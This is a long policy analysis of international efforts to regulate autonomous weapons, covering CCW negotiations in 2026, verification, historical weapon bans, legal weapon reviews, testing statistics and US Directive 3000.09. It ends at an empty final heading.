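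The United States prefers voluntary norms, as Jurist reports from the November conference. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that only arranged consultations, although it had supported a similar one the year before. The American delegation feared a path towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a stronger argument for this policy. It argues that China accepts the benefits of agreements and evades their obligations, so rules on AI would mostly restrain America. Its evidence comes from trade agreements, where the benefit of cheating is more obvious than it is with a drone that attacks the wrong people. Voluntary norms don't solve the problem either, because China can ignore those even more easily.

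China has been more encouraging in tone. It supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. A treaty that included all the major military powers would cover far more of the relevant weapons than one without them, which is a good argument for seeking consensus. But in September China named no weapon that it would give up, and insisting on consensus allows it to support the talks for years without having to give one up.

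Turkey's objections are more legal. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires weapon reviews, and it does not want the Geneva drafting to turn that treaty's duties into universal law. This concern is fair when applied to the set of elements, which uses "must" in several places. Turkey also opposes a new treaty, but the concern is weaker there because a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. It also rejects any reading of the text that would require constant human control at every phase, or the sharing of source code or training data.

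Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. According to Jurist, the majority view was that existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria also argued that the GGE had discussed the hard questions for years and would not settle them without a mandate to negotiate. The most serious objection is that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out some of the forces best able to build these weapons. The treaty's supporters would still gain rules among themselves, and they hope it would also influence countries that do not join. That hope depends on whether earlier bans changed anyone's conduct.

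### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew in the year before the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) notes that 42 states declared an urgent need to regulate in a September 2025 statement. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them CCW parties. Halfway through the conference, its count reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These numbers measure slightly different things, and Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, so some may not firmly support one. Still, the CCW has only 128 parties, and a clear majority at the conference initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding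 protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal was weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. Around 2:00 on Saturday the text on the screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

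The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to do this, after which states will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the decision as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters will have to seek one elsewhere. The Swiss view has some basis, since the group got two more years and a protocol is still possible, but the two governments that weakened the text in September can refuse a protocol in 2028.

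Consensus here means that a decision passes only if no state objects. A majority cannot force a decision by vote, so a government content with the present situation can wait. The majority wants an outcome before the session ends, so it has to offer the objector concessions, and the objector can ask for more as the deadline approaches. Russia could block negotiations without persuading anyone that they were a bad idea. Its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given it no instructions to agree to them.

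Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations, and that these states may later follow rules they accepted themselves. Britain, for example, considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. The September text is some evidence for this argument, because the United States, Russia and China all let it pass. But the text lost most of a page of safeguards to reach consensus.

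### Routes around the veto

A majority could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and could convene a negotiating conference with its own rules of procedure. If that conference also decided by vote, no single country could block a treaty. Willing governments could also negotiate a stand-alone treaty outside the UN, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Either way, the opponents would probably stay out, and the treaty would not bind them. Russia already calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. The supporters could also keep drafting in the GGE until 2028 and use the prospect of an outside treaty as pressure, though this would work only if the opponents minded such a treaty.

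SIPRI (2025) lists political commitments as another option. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding set of good practices that the United States launched in 2023. Governments that endorsed it promised, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to deactivate them. Its practical work seems to have faded, since CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes its help for less experienced militaries in the past tense and suggests that another process, REAIM, could take over that work.

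REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in 2023. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Pandey (2026) in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. Ukraine did so even though a country at war has the most to lose from promises about its weapons. The American and Chinese refusal to sign even a voluntary text weakens the argument that great powers reject treaties only because treaties are binding. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* likewise describes both Washington and Beijing as abandoning such initiatives. CFR argues that middle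 powers should carry on without worrying much about whether the two take part.

### Could anyone check compliance?

If the major powers signed a treaty, each would still need a way to verify that the others were complying, and the recent record of arms control is discouraging. Uppsala University (2026) notes that the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 and that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It concludes that verification is possible but requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. This conclusion is plausible but can't be treated as a general rule, because it rests on a small number of treaties, nearly all about nuclear weapons.

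Observers can see missiles, but a drone's autonomy may depend only on its software. If an observer jams the radio link and the drone still attacks, it has some onboard guidance, but the pilot may have marked the target before losing contact. A working video link proves only that somebody could have been watching the screen.

Inspectors with access to the software could read the code, test how the weapon selects targets and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Later they could pick drones at random from a large depot and compare their hashes with the original. If 5% of the drones carry different software, checking 20 gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and checking 59 gives about a 95% chance.

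That calculation is optimistic. It covers only the depots the owner has declared. The inspectors also have to trust the chip that reports the fingerprint, and the owner could install new software after they leave. Verification would be harder still if the treaty applied a capability test, because a drone with a decent camera and processor may need only a software update to become autonomous. Governments would also have to let foreigners read their weapons' code, which might show an enemy how to defeat those weapons. Turkey has ruled out a duty to share source code. Even the December draft made the exchange of practices on legal reviews voluntary, with exceptions for national security and trade secrets.

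Logs would reveal less about how a weapon works. The control station could record the sensor image, the time, the position, the software version and any command from the operator. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so deleting or changing an entry would create a detectable mismatch. Every evening the army could send only the latest hash to a neutral body. The hash would reveal nothing about operations, but if a drone later hit a bus, the neutral body could use it to check whether the records the army handed over were those made at the time.

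Such records could show that software selected the bus, or that an operator approved the strike four seconds after the image appeared, but not that the operator understood the image. They also could not rule out that the army flew other drones without logging them, and an army might enter false data. A drone that has lost its link to jamming can't send its records home and destroys its own memory when it explodes, yet autonomy matters most on those flights.

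Investigators can also start from the strike itself. Wreckage identifies the model and sometimes contains readable memory. Phone videos show whether the victims were visibly civilians, and recordings of radio traffic may show whether the drone was receiving commands. This evidence can be enough to prove which model hit a bus, but proving that no person chose the bus as a target usually requires the owner's records as well. After five years, analysts still haven't settled whether people chose the targets of the drones in Libya.

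The deletion of traceability in September therefore affects verification as well as accountability. Even in a text without inspections, a traceability rule could have given states a reason to keep the records investigators need. Without such records, an accused government can deny the charge for years, and in the repeated game such long delays made cheating advantageous.

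## The record of earlier weapon bans and the laws of war

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope it would change how armies behave, perhaps even those of governments that refuse to join. Governments have been signing treaties about how to fight since the nineteenth century, so researchers can check whether earlier ones had this effect. The results are mixed, but they give some idea of which bans work.

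### Do members of treaties behave better?

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose, then used regression to test whether members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, controlling for strategy, war aims, military strength and the length of the war. They found no evidence that members did, and the result was the same for democracies, for wars in which both sides were members, and for the sample without the two world wars.

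Strategy mattered much more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and long wars, and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war economy. If so, a government with the same expectation could order autonomous weapons to attack civilians regardless of any treaty it had signed.

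James Morrow looked at more kinds of conduct and was somewhat more optimistic. His data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991. According to Chilton's review of his work, Morrow took each pair of enemies and rated how well each side complied with the law on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians. Morrow had evidence for 947 ratings, of which 41% were full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% noncompliance (*The Laws of War as an International Institution*, 2009).

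The main pattern was reciprocity, meaning that each side's conduct tended to follow the other's. In over 90% of cases, the conduct of two enemies differed by no more than one level on the four-level scale. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow's later book puts the difference at 28 to 162%, depending on the comparison. Democracies also behaved better when they had ratified the treaty, but ratification made no difference to other governments' behaviour.

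Stronger reciprocity has a drawback, because it makes violations more likely to lead to further violations. Morrow found that full compliance was modestly but noticeably more common when both sides had ratified. Two enemies might also behave alike simply because they are fighting the same brutal war. Morrow's statistical correction for the influence each side has on the other makes the result more credible but can't rule out every shared cause.

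Compliance depended at least as much on the issue at stake as on the treaty. It was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's explanation is that any soldier with a rifle can murder a civilian, but soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders give it to them. When individuals commit many violations on their own, the enemy can't tell whether a massacre was government policy, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply.

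Autonomous weapons could fall on either side of this divide. A large loitering munition that only a headquarters can release is more like gas, while a cheap drone that an infantryman can switch into search mode is more like a rifle. Accidents would make agreements harder to keep, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier leaves the same wreckage as one sent to destroy the bus. Suppose two enemies agree to keep autonomous weapons out of towns, and each month there is a 5% chance of an accident that looks deliberate. If the first such accident ends the agreement, then even if neither side chooses to break it, the agreement has a 54% chance of lasting a year (0.95¹²).

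Hoffman and colleagues (2022) pooled 224 quantitative studies of treaties in six fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects, but treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, security, the environment and maritime issues had no measurable benefit overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency did not help. Larger negotiating forums also tended to produce less effective treaties, possibly because seeking consensus among more governments weakens the text. Hoffman and colleagues call this relationship only suggestive, but it fits what happened in Geneva in September.

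To compare such different studies, Hoffman's team converted the results to z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. This is a reasonable test of whether treaties had a detectable effect, but it can't measure how many lives a humanitarian treaty saved. Governments may agree to tough enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply, so adding sanctions to a treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve less than the correlation between enforcement and effectiveness implies.

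### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted only civilians killed on purpose, and Morrow found the worst compliance on the treatment of civilians. Civilians usually can't retaliate, so reciprocity does little to protect them. Morrow also found that ratification by both sides had an effect only through reciprocity.

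Other countries may still be able to punish the attacker. Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, re-examined the wars of 1900 to 2003 and looked at each country's allies and trading partners. Countries killed fewer civilians when more of these partners had ratified treaties against targeting civilians. Appel and Prorok infer that governments hold back when they expect sanctions from countries they depend on. This suggests that members of a treaty without the great powers might still influence a great power that trades with them.

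A harder problem for all this research is that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 60 of 100 states intend to spare civilians and 40 do not. If 54 of the first group and 10 of the second join a treaty, and every state then does what it always intended, 84% of members will spare civilians and only 17% of non-members will. Comparing the two groups would make the treaty look very successful even though it had not changed any state's behaviour.

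Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised this problem about a treaty on monetary policy. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection was a problem but replied that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and improve their behaviour. Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, which would make members look worse than non-members. Simmons adds that non-members may also come to follow a treaty's norms, which would narrow the difference between the two groups.

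Even excellent compliance with a treaty may not show that the treaty changed what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states often comply because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway. The Geneva prohibitions on autonomous weapons are open to this criticism because they mostly restate existing law.

Most of these studies also leave out civil wars, where the evidence is less encouraging. Bussmann and Schneider found that civilians in civil wars faced greater risk the more time had passed since ratification of the relevant Geneva treaties. This doesn't show that the treaties caused the killing, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that humanitarian norms gain influence over time. Current wars are no more reassuring. The Geneva Academy estimates that hostilities killed more than 100,000 civilians in each of 2024 and 2025 (The Brussels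 Times, *International humanitarian law 'on brink of collapse', warns report*). In *The State of IHL* (Voss, Casey-Maslen and Patja 2026), the head of the project behind that estimate describes more than 20 years of decline. An essay from the American Academy in Berlin argues that even weakened law keeps pressure on armies to limit civilian deaths. Both could be right, because a death toll can't show how many people would have died without the law.

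### Four bans compared

Individual bans are easier to interpret than averages across hundreds of treaties, although four cases can't prove a general rule.

| Ban | Military value | Ease of detection | Who enforces it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Fairly easy after use | Each state | No confirmed use in battle |
| Chemical weapons (1925, 1993) | Limited against protected troops | Fairly easy after use | Enemies who can retaliate, later also inspectors | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some attacks continue |
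| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Disputed | Easy to find, harder to attribute | Members and campaigners | Millions destroyed, heavy use by non-members, five withdrawals |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare (1930, 1936) | Very high | Easy | Enemies who can retaliate, courts after the war | Collapsed in the Second World War |

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons most like to cite the ban on blinding lasers. Governments agreed to that ban by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), before any army had used such lasers widely. But it covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up very little, because they kept their laser rangefinders, target designators and dazzlers.

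Chemical weapons are a harder test, because armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use but had no inspectors. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, partly because each feared retaliation. Japan used gas against China, which could not respond in kind, and Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspections, and by July 2023 its member states had destroyed the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. But Syria's government continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

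Slow detection of violations weakens an agreement, but fast detection doesn't save one when compliance would mean giving up a decisive weapon. The submarine rules failed even though violations were obvious. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine normally had to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. A captain who obeyed had to surface, where a hidden gun or an aircraft could destroy the submarine, and he had no room aboard for the survivors. Germany had accepted the protocol but abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

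Anti-personnel mines are the closest comparison, since they are crude autonomous weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits making, storing, transferring or using them. The ICRC credits it with the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

Casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war have been rising. UN News (2025) reported 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024, 90% of them civilians. For 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives a total of at least 6,929, the highest since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Much of the increase comes from Myanmar and Syria, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These totals include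 casualties from unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and many are in countries that never joined the treaty. The totals are therefore poor evidence of whether members comply, but they do show how little the treaty protects people from non-members.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for decades it mostly behaved like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it made no new mines, used them in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. This is about the best evidence that a ban can influence countries outside it, but it isn't conclusive, because the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, before the treaty existed. This restraint may not last. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets commanders use banned mines anywhere,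 provided the mines deactivate themselves after a time.

### Leaving the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland formally gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states left that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, reducing membership from 166 states to 161. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the military threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in that war, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

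Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. They replied in December that the treaty doesn't allow suspension either, but they had no means of making Ukraine comply. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) cites Ukrainian social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals there are already making anti-personnel mines.

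These cases show how a humanitarian ban can fail when a member fears invasion by a country that hasn't accepted it. The five governments decided that the danger from Russia was greater than the danger mines pose to civilians, which they did not claim had lessened. But fear of Russia doesn't always lead to withdrawal, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, and the great majority of members face no similar threat.

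An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure, probably with less warning. A country that leaves the mine ban has to wait six months and then buy or build mines, which its neighbours can observe. A country with thousands of piloted drones might need only a software update to make them autonomous. A long notice period would help if governments respected it, but a government that expected an imminent attack could install the update immediately and defend its legality afterwards.

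### Conditions for a successful ban

Sean Watts, a law-of-war specialist, has proposed six characteristics that make weapons easier or harder to regulate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, ask instead whether governments want a restriction and whether they could make one work. The table applies both sets of criteria to autonomous weapons in general.

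| Condition | Bans do better when | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (Watts) | The weapon offers little advantage | Unfavourable: they can keep attacking when the enemy jams radio links |
| Novelty (Watts) | History gives no clear answer | Neutral |
| Deployment (Watts) | Few armies rely on it | Mixed: ship defences are common, weapons that seek out people much less so |
| Medical compatibility (Watts) | Doctors can't treat the wounds by normal methods | Unfavourable: the wounds come from ordinary bullets and explosives |
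| Disruptiveness (Watts) | Powerful states fear it will upset the existing order | Mixed: cheap drones help weaker forces, but great powers also want them |
| Notoriety (Watts) | The public finds it repugnant | Favourable: campaigners have made "killer robots" famous |
| Value against horror (Scharre and Lamberth) | Its perceived horror outweighs its military value | Unfavourable against radars, closer against people |
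| Clarity (Scharre and Lamberth) | Everyone can tell what the ban covers | Unfavourable: one drone may work with or without a pilot |
| Verification (Scharre and Lamberth) | States can check that others comply | Unfavourable: the difference may be only software |
| Number of states (Scharre and Lamberth) | Only a few have to agree | Unfavourable: many can build or modify drones |

A ban on all autonomous weapons scores badly on these conditions. Campaigners can influence two of the conditions rated favourable or mixed, notoriety and early deployment, but a war can change those two fastest. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people scores better on deployment and on the balance between military value and horror. It also draws a clearer line between banned and permitted weapons, because a weapon built to recognise human shapes is hard to present as an anti-tank weapon. However,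 it is no easier to verify, and infantry are an important target in the war where these drones have developed most.

Watts, Scharre and Lamberth derived their conditions from past cases, so the conditions' fit with those cases does not make the table a forecast. Adding up the rows would also make no sense, because a single condition can be decisive. The submarine rules were clear and violations were easy to see, yet military value alone was enough to make the rules fail.

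### Does public opposition hold?

Public repugnance has helped to sustain some bans. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that it also has legal weight, because the Martens clause, a long-standing provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% supported them. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries in late 2020, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found 62% opposed and 21% in favour. That poll predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made attack drones widely familiar, so it is weak evidence of public opinion in 2026.

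Public opinion also depends on circumstances that plain survey questions leave out. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, ran two survey experiments that gave Americans different information before asking their views. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In a later American experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons operated by humans. Tests showing fewer errors could therefore weaken opposition, at least among people who object more to the errors than to autonomous weapons in principle.

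Reciprocity matters to the public as well. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, tested whether public opinion pressures governments to follow the laws of war. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. All these respondents were safe and answering hypothetical questions about weapons that most of them had never seen. People who expect an invasion may care even more about which weapons the enemy has, and the five governments that left the mine ban were all democracies.

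## Weapon reviews and testing before use

A government can check its own weapons without an agreement with an enemy. For most governments this is already a legal duty, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states, requires a legal review of every new weapon. Lawyers conduct the review but depend on engineers for much of the evidence, for example on whether a munition will mistake a tractor for a tank.

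### How a legal review works

The duty to review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. A state that buys a foreign munition must therefore review it, even if the seller's government has already done so. Governments that conduct reviews generally treat a major modification as a new weapon, so a scout drone that gains a warhead and target-recognition software would need its own review.

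Reviewers have to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They typically ask these questions:

- Does a treaty or customary rule ban this type of weapon, as with blinding lasers?
- Does it cause unnecessary suffering, for example through fragments that X-rays can't detect?
- Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
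- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Autonomy matters most to the question of whether a weapon can be directed at a specific target. A rifle passes easily because a soldier aims it. A loitering munition's software does part of the aiming, so reviewers need to know how well its target profile distinguishes tanks from other vehicles where the army plans to use it. They might approve it for open desert but not for towns, and have that restriction written into the operating manual.

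Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, because a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully. This keeps the task manageable, but reviews therefore give little protection against a commander who orders munitions to hit every vehicle leaving a besieged town.

Article 36 lets each state decide who conducts the review. In the United States, military lawyers in the service that wants the weapon usually do it. Sweden has used a separate delegation since 1974, with experts in law, medicine, military affairs and weapons technology. A doctor on the panel can question a manufacturer's description of the wounds a weapon causes, and an engineer can ask why nobody tested it in fog. The delegation can ask for changes to the design or limits on use, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to the government. The American reviewers are closer to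 the people who know the weapon, but they are also less independent of the service that wants it.

Neither country routinely publishes its review findings, and Article 36 does not require them to. Governments keep reviews secret to protect classified performance data, trade secrets and confidential legal advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether lawyers approved a weapon because it did well in difficult tests or because they never saw results from such tests.

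Only about 20 states are publicly known to have a regular review procedure, although the protocol has more than 170 parties. The true number is probably higher, since some governments don't publicize their procedures. Many small countries rarely buy new weapons, but even they can now buy drones with target-recognition software, and they may have no one qualified to examine them.

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are outside the protocol. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the protocol existed, but treats this as national policy. The ICRC argues that every state must review its weapons, because a state can't respect the ban on unlawful weapons without finding out which ones are unlawful. Turkey objects to reading the Geneva text in a way that applies Article 36 to it. A country that reviews weapons only as policy can stop or weaken its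 reviews without breaking a treaty.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers fly a munition n times over a test range with both tanks and civilian vehicles, and it never attacks a civilian vehicle. If each flight independently has probability p of such an attack, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

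| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or about 4,700 flights if there is one failure. A weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 flights meets that standard, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure.

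An army might not need such a low bound. If soldiers on the same missions attacked the wrong target once in 200 attempts, 600 flights without such an error would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the munition did better. Researchers would still have to measure how often the soldiers made that error.

The number of flights can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the munition passes a civilian truck on only one flight in ten, 3,000 flights contain just 300 opportunities to attack one, and the bound is 1% per encounter. Repeating the same scenes also adds little evidence, because software that correctly ignores a red tractor on Monday will probably ignore the same tractor in the same light on Tuesday. If engineers use the same 30 scenes a hundred times each, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which give a bound of about 10%.

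Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, and it lets engineers test situations too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running across a road. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If the simulation never puts mud on the camera lenses, a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how the system behaves when its lenses are muddy.

### Why the evidence expires

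The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the munition fails once in 10,000 flights over the desert where engineers tested it, but once in 50 over towns. If a fifth of its flights are over towns and the rest are over that desert, it will fail about once in 245 flights.

Enemy tactics can undermine the bound even faster, because an enemy doesn't choose situations at random. An enemy who works out that the software identifies tanks by their hot engines and long barrels could put heaters and pipes on farm trucks to draw munitions away from the real tanks. A mistake that never occurred in testing could then occur on nearly every flight.

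For statistical purposes, a munition with changed software is a different weapon. Engineers who retrain a neural network on pictures of snow may also change how it classifies vehicles in sand. They can replay sensor recordings from earlier flights through the new version, which will catch many new errors without new flights. But a recording can't show what the cameras would have seen if the new software had turned left where the old version turned right. At 50 test flights a day, 3,000 flights take 60 days, so an army that changes its software every week would replace each version before it finished testing it.

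A single legal review can also become outdated, because the army may no longer use the software that the lawyers approved. Lawyers and engineers have proposed several ways to keep reviews current. Reviewers could first examine a weapon while designers can still change it cheaply, then again before purchase and before use. They could repeat the review whenever an update affects how the weapon selects targets, as the Geneva drafts also propose. Armies could prevent weapons from learning in the field, so that every change passes through an office that can test it. Reviewers could also approve certain kinds of update in advance, such as better navigation, and examine only changes that go further.

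Approving minor updates in advance seems the most practical option for an army at war, but someone has to decide what counts as minor. Ten small updates might each pass but together produce a weapon that the original reviewers would have rejected. Reviewers could help prevent this by comparing every update with the version they last approved, instead of with the previous update.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

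The United States adds a further check for some autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. As of early December no revised version appears to be public, so the rules below come from the January 2023 text.

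Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for input. Operators need a display they can readily understand, information about the weapon's status and a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

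The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while completing the mission. It gives no number, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon would expect 300 failure-free trials or 30,000.

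Certain weapons also need senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check its design, its risks to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check the test results, training, completed legal review and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

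Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on its intended use:

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewless boat against drones | No | Defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle |
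| Autonomous jammer that disables radars without destroying them | No | No lethal or physical force |
| Supervised sentry gun that fires at people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks | Yes | Selects its own targets |
| The same munition with substantially different targeting software | Yes, again | Outside the earlier approval |

The exemptions are reasonable for a gun firing over open water, but they also cover some weapons that could kill the wrong people, such as an air-defence battery that might mistake an airliner for a missile. The directive doesn't cover mines at all.

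The word "intended" leaves a larger gap. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if its software could do more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether it attacks. If the military has no plans to use the autonomous capability, the drone does not need senior review. The directive forbids commanders to go beyond the exempt uses without approval, but they will have a strong reason to do so when the enemy jams the radio link.

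The definition of a target group creates a similar difficulty. As in the Geneva text, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is hard to argue that the operator selected each target, and the directive doesn't address this case.

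The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, a long series of small changes should also trigger a review. But the service that owns the weapon has to notice that the changes add up. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, though only if a service asks.

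The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. Speed matters because a known fault can go on killing people until somebody fixes it. However, each fix also makes some earlier test results less relevant.

When military need is urgent, any of the approving officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But senior review is how top officials confirm that others have carried out those duties properly, and a commander who wants new munitions within three weeks will pressure testers and lawyers too.

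### What the public knows about its use

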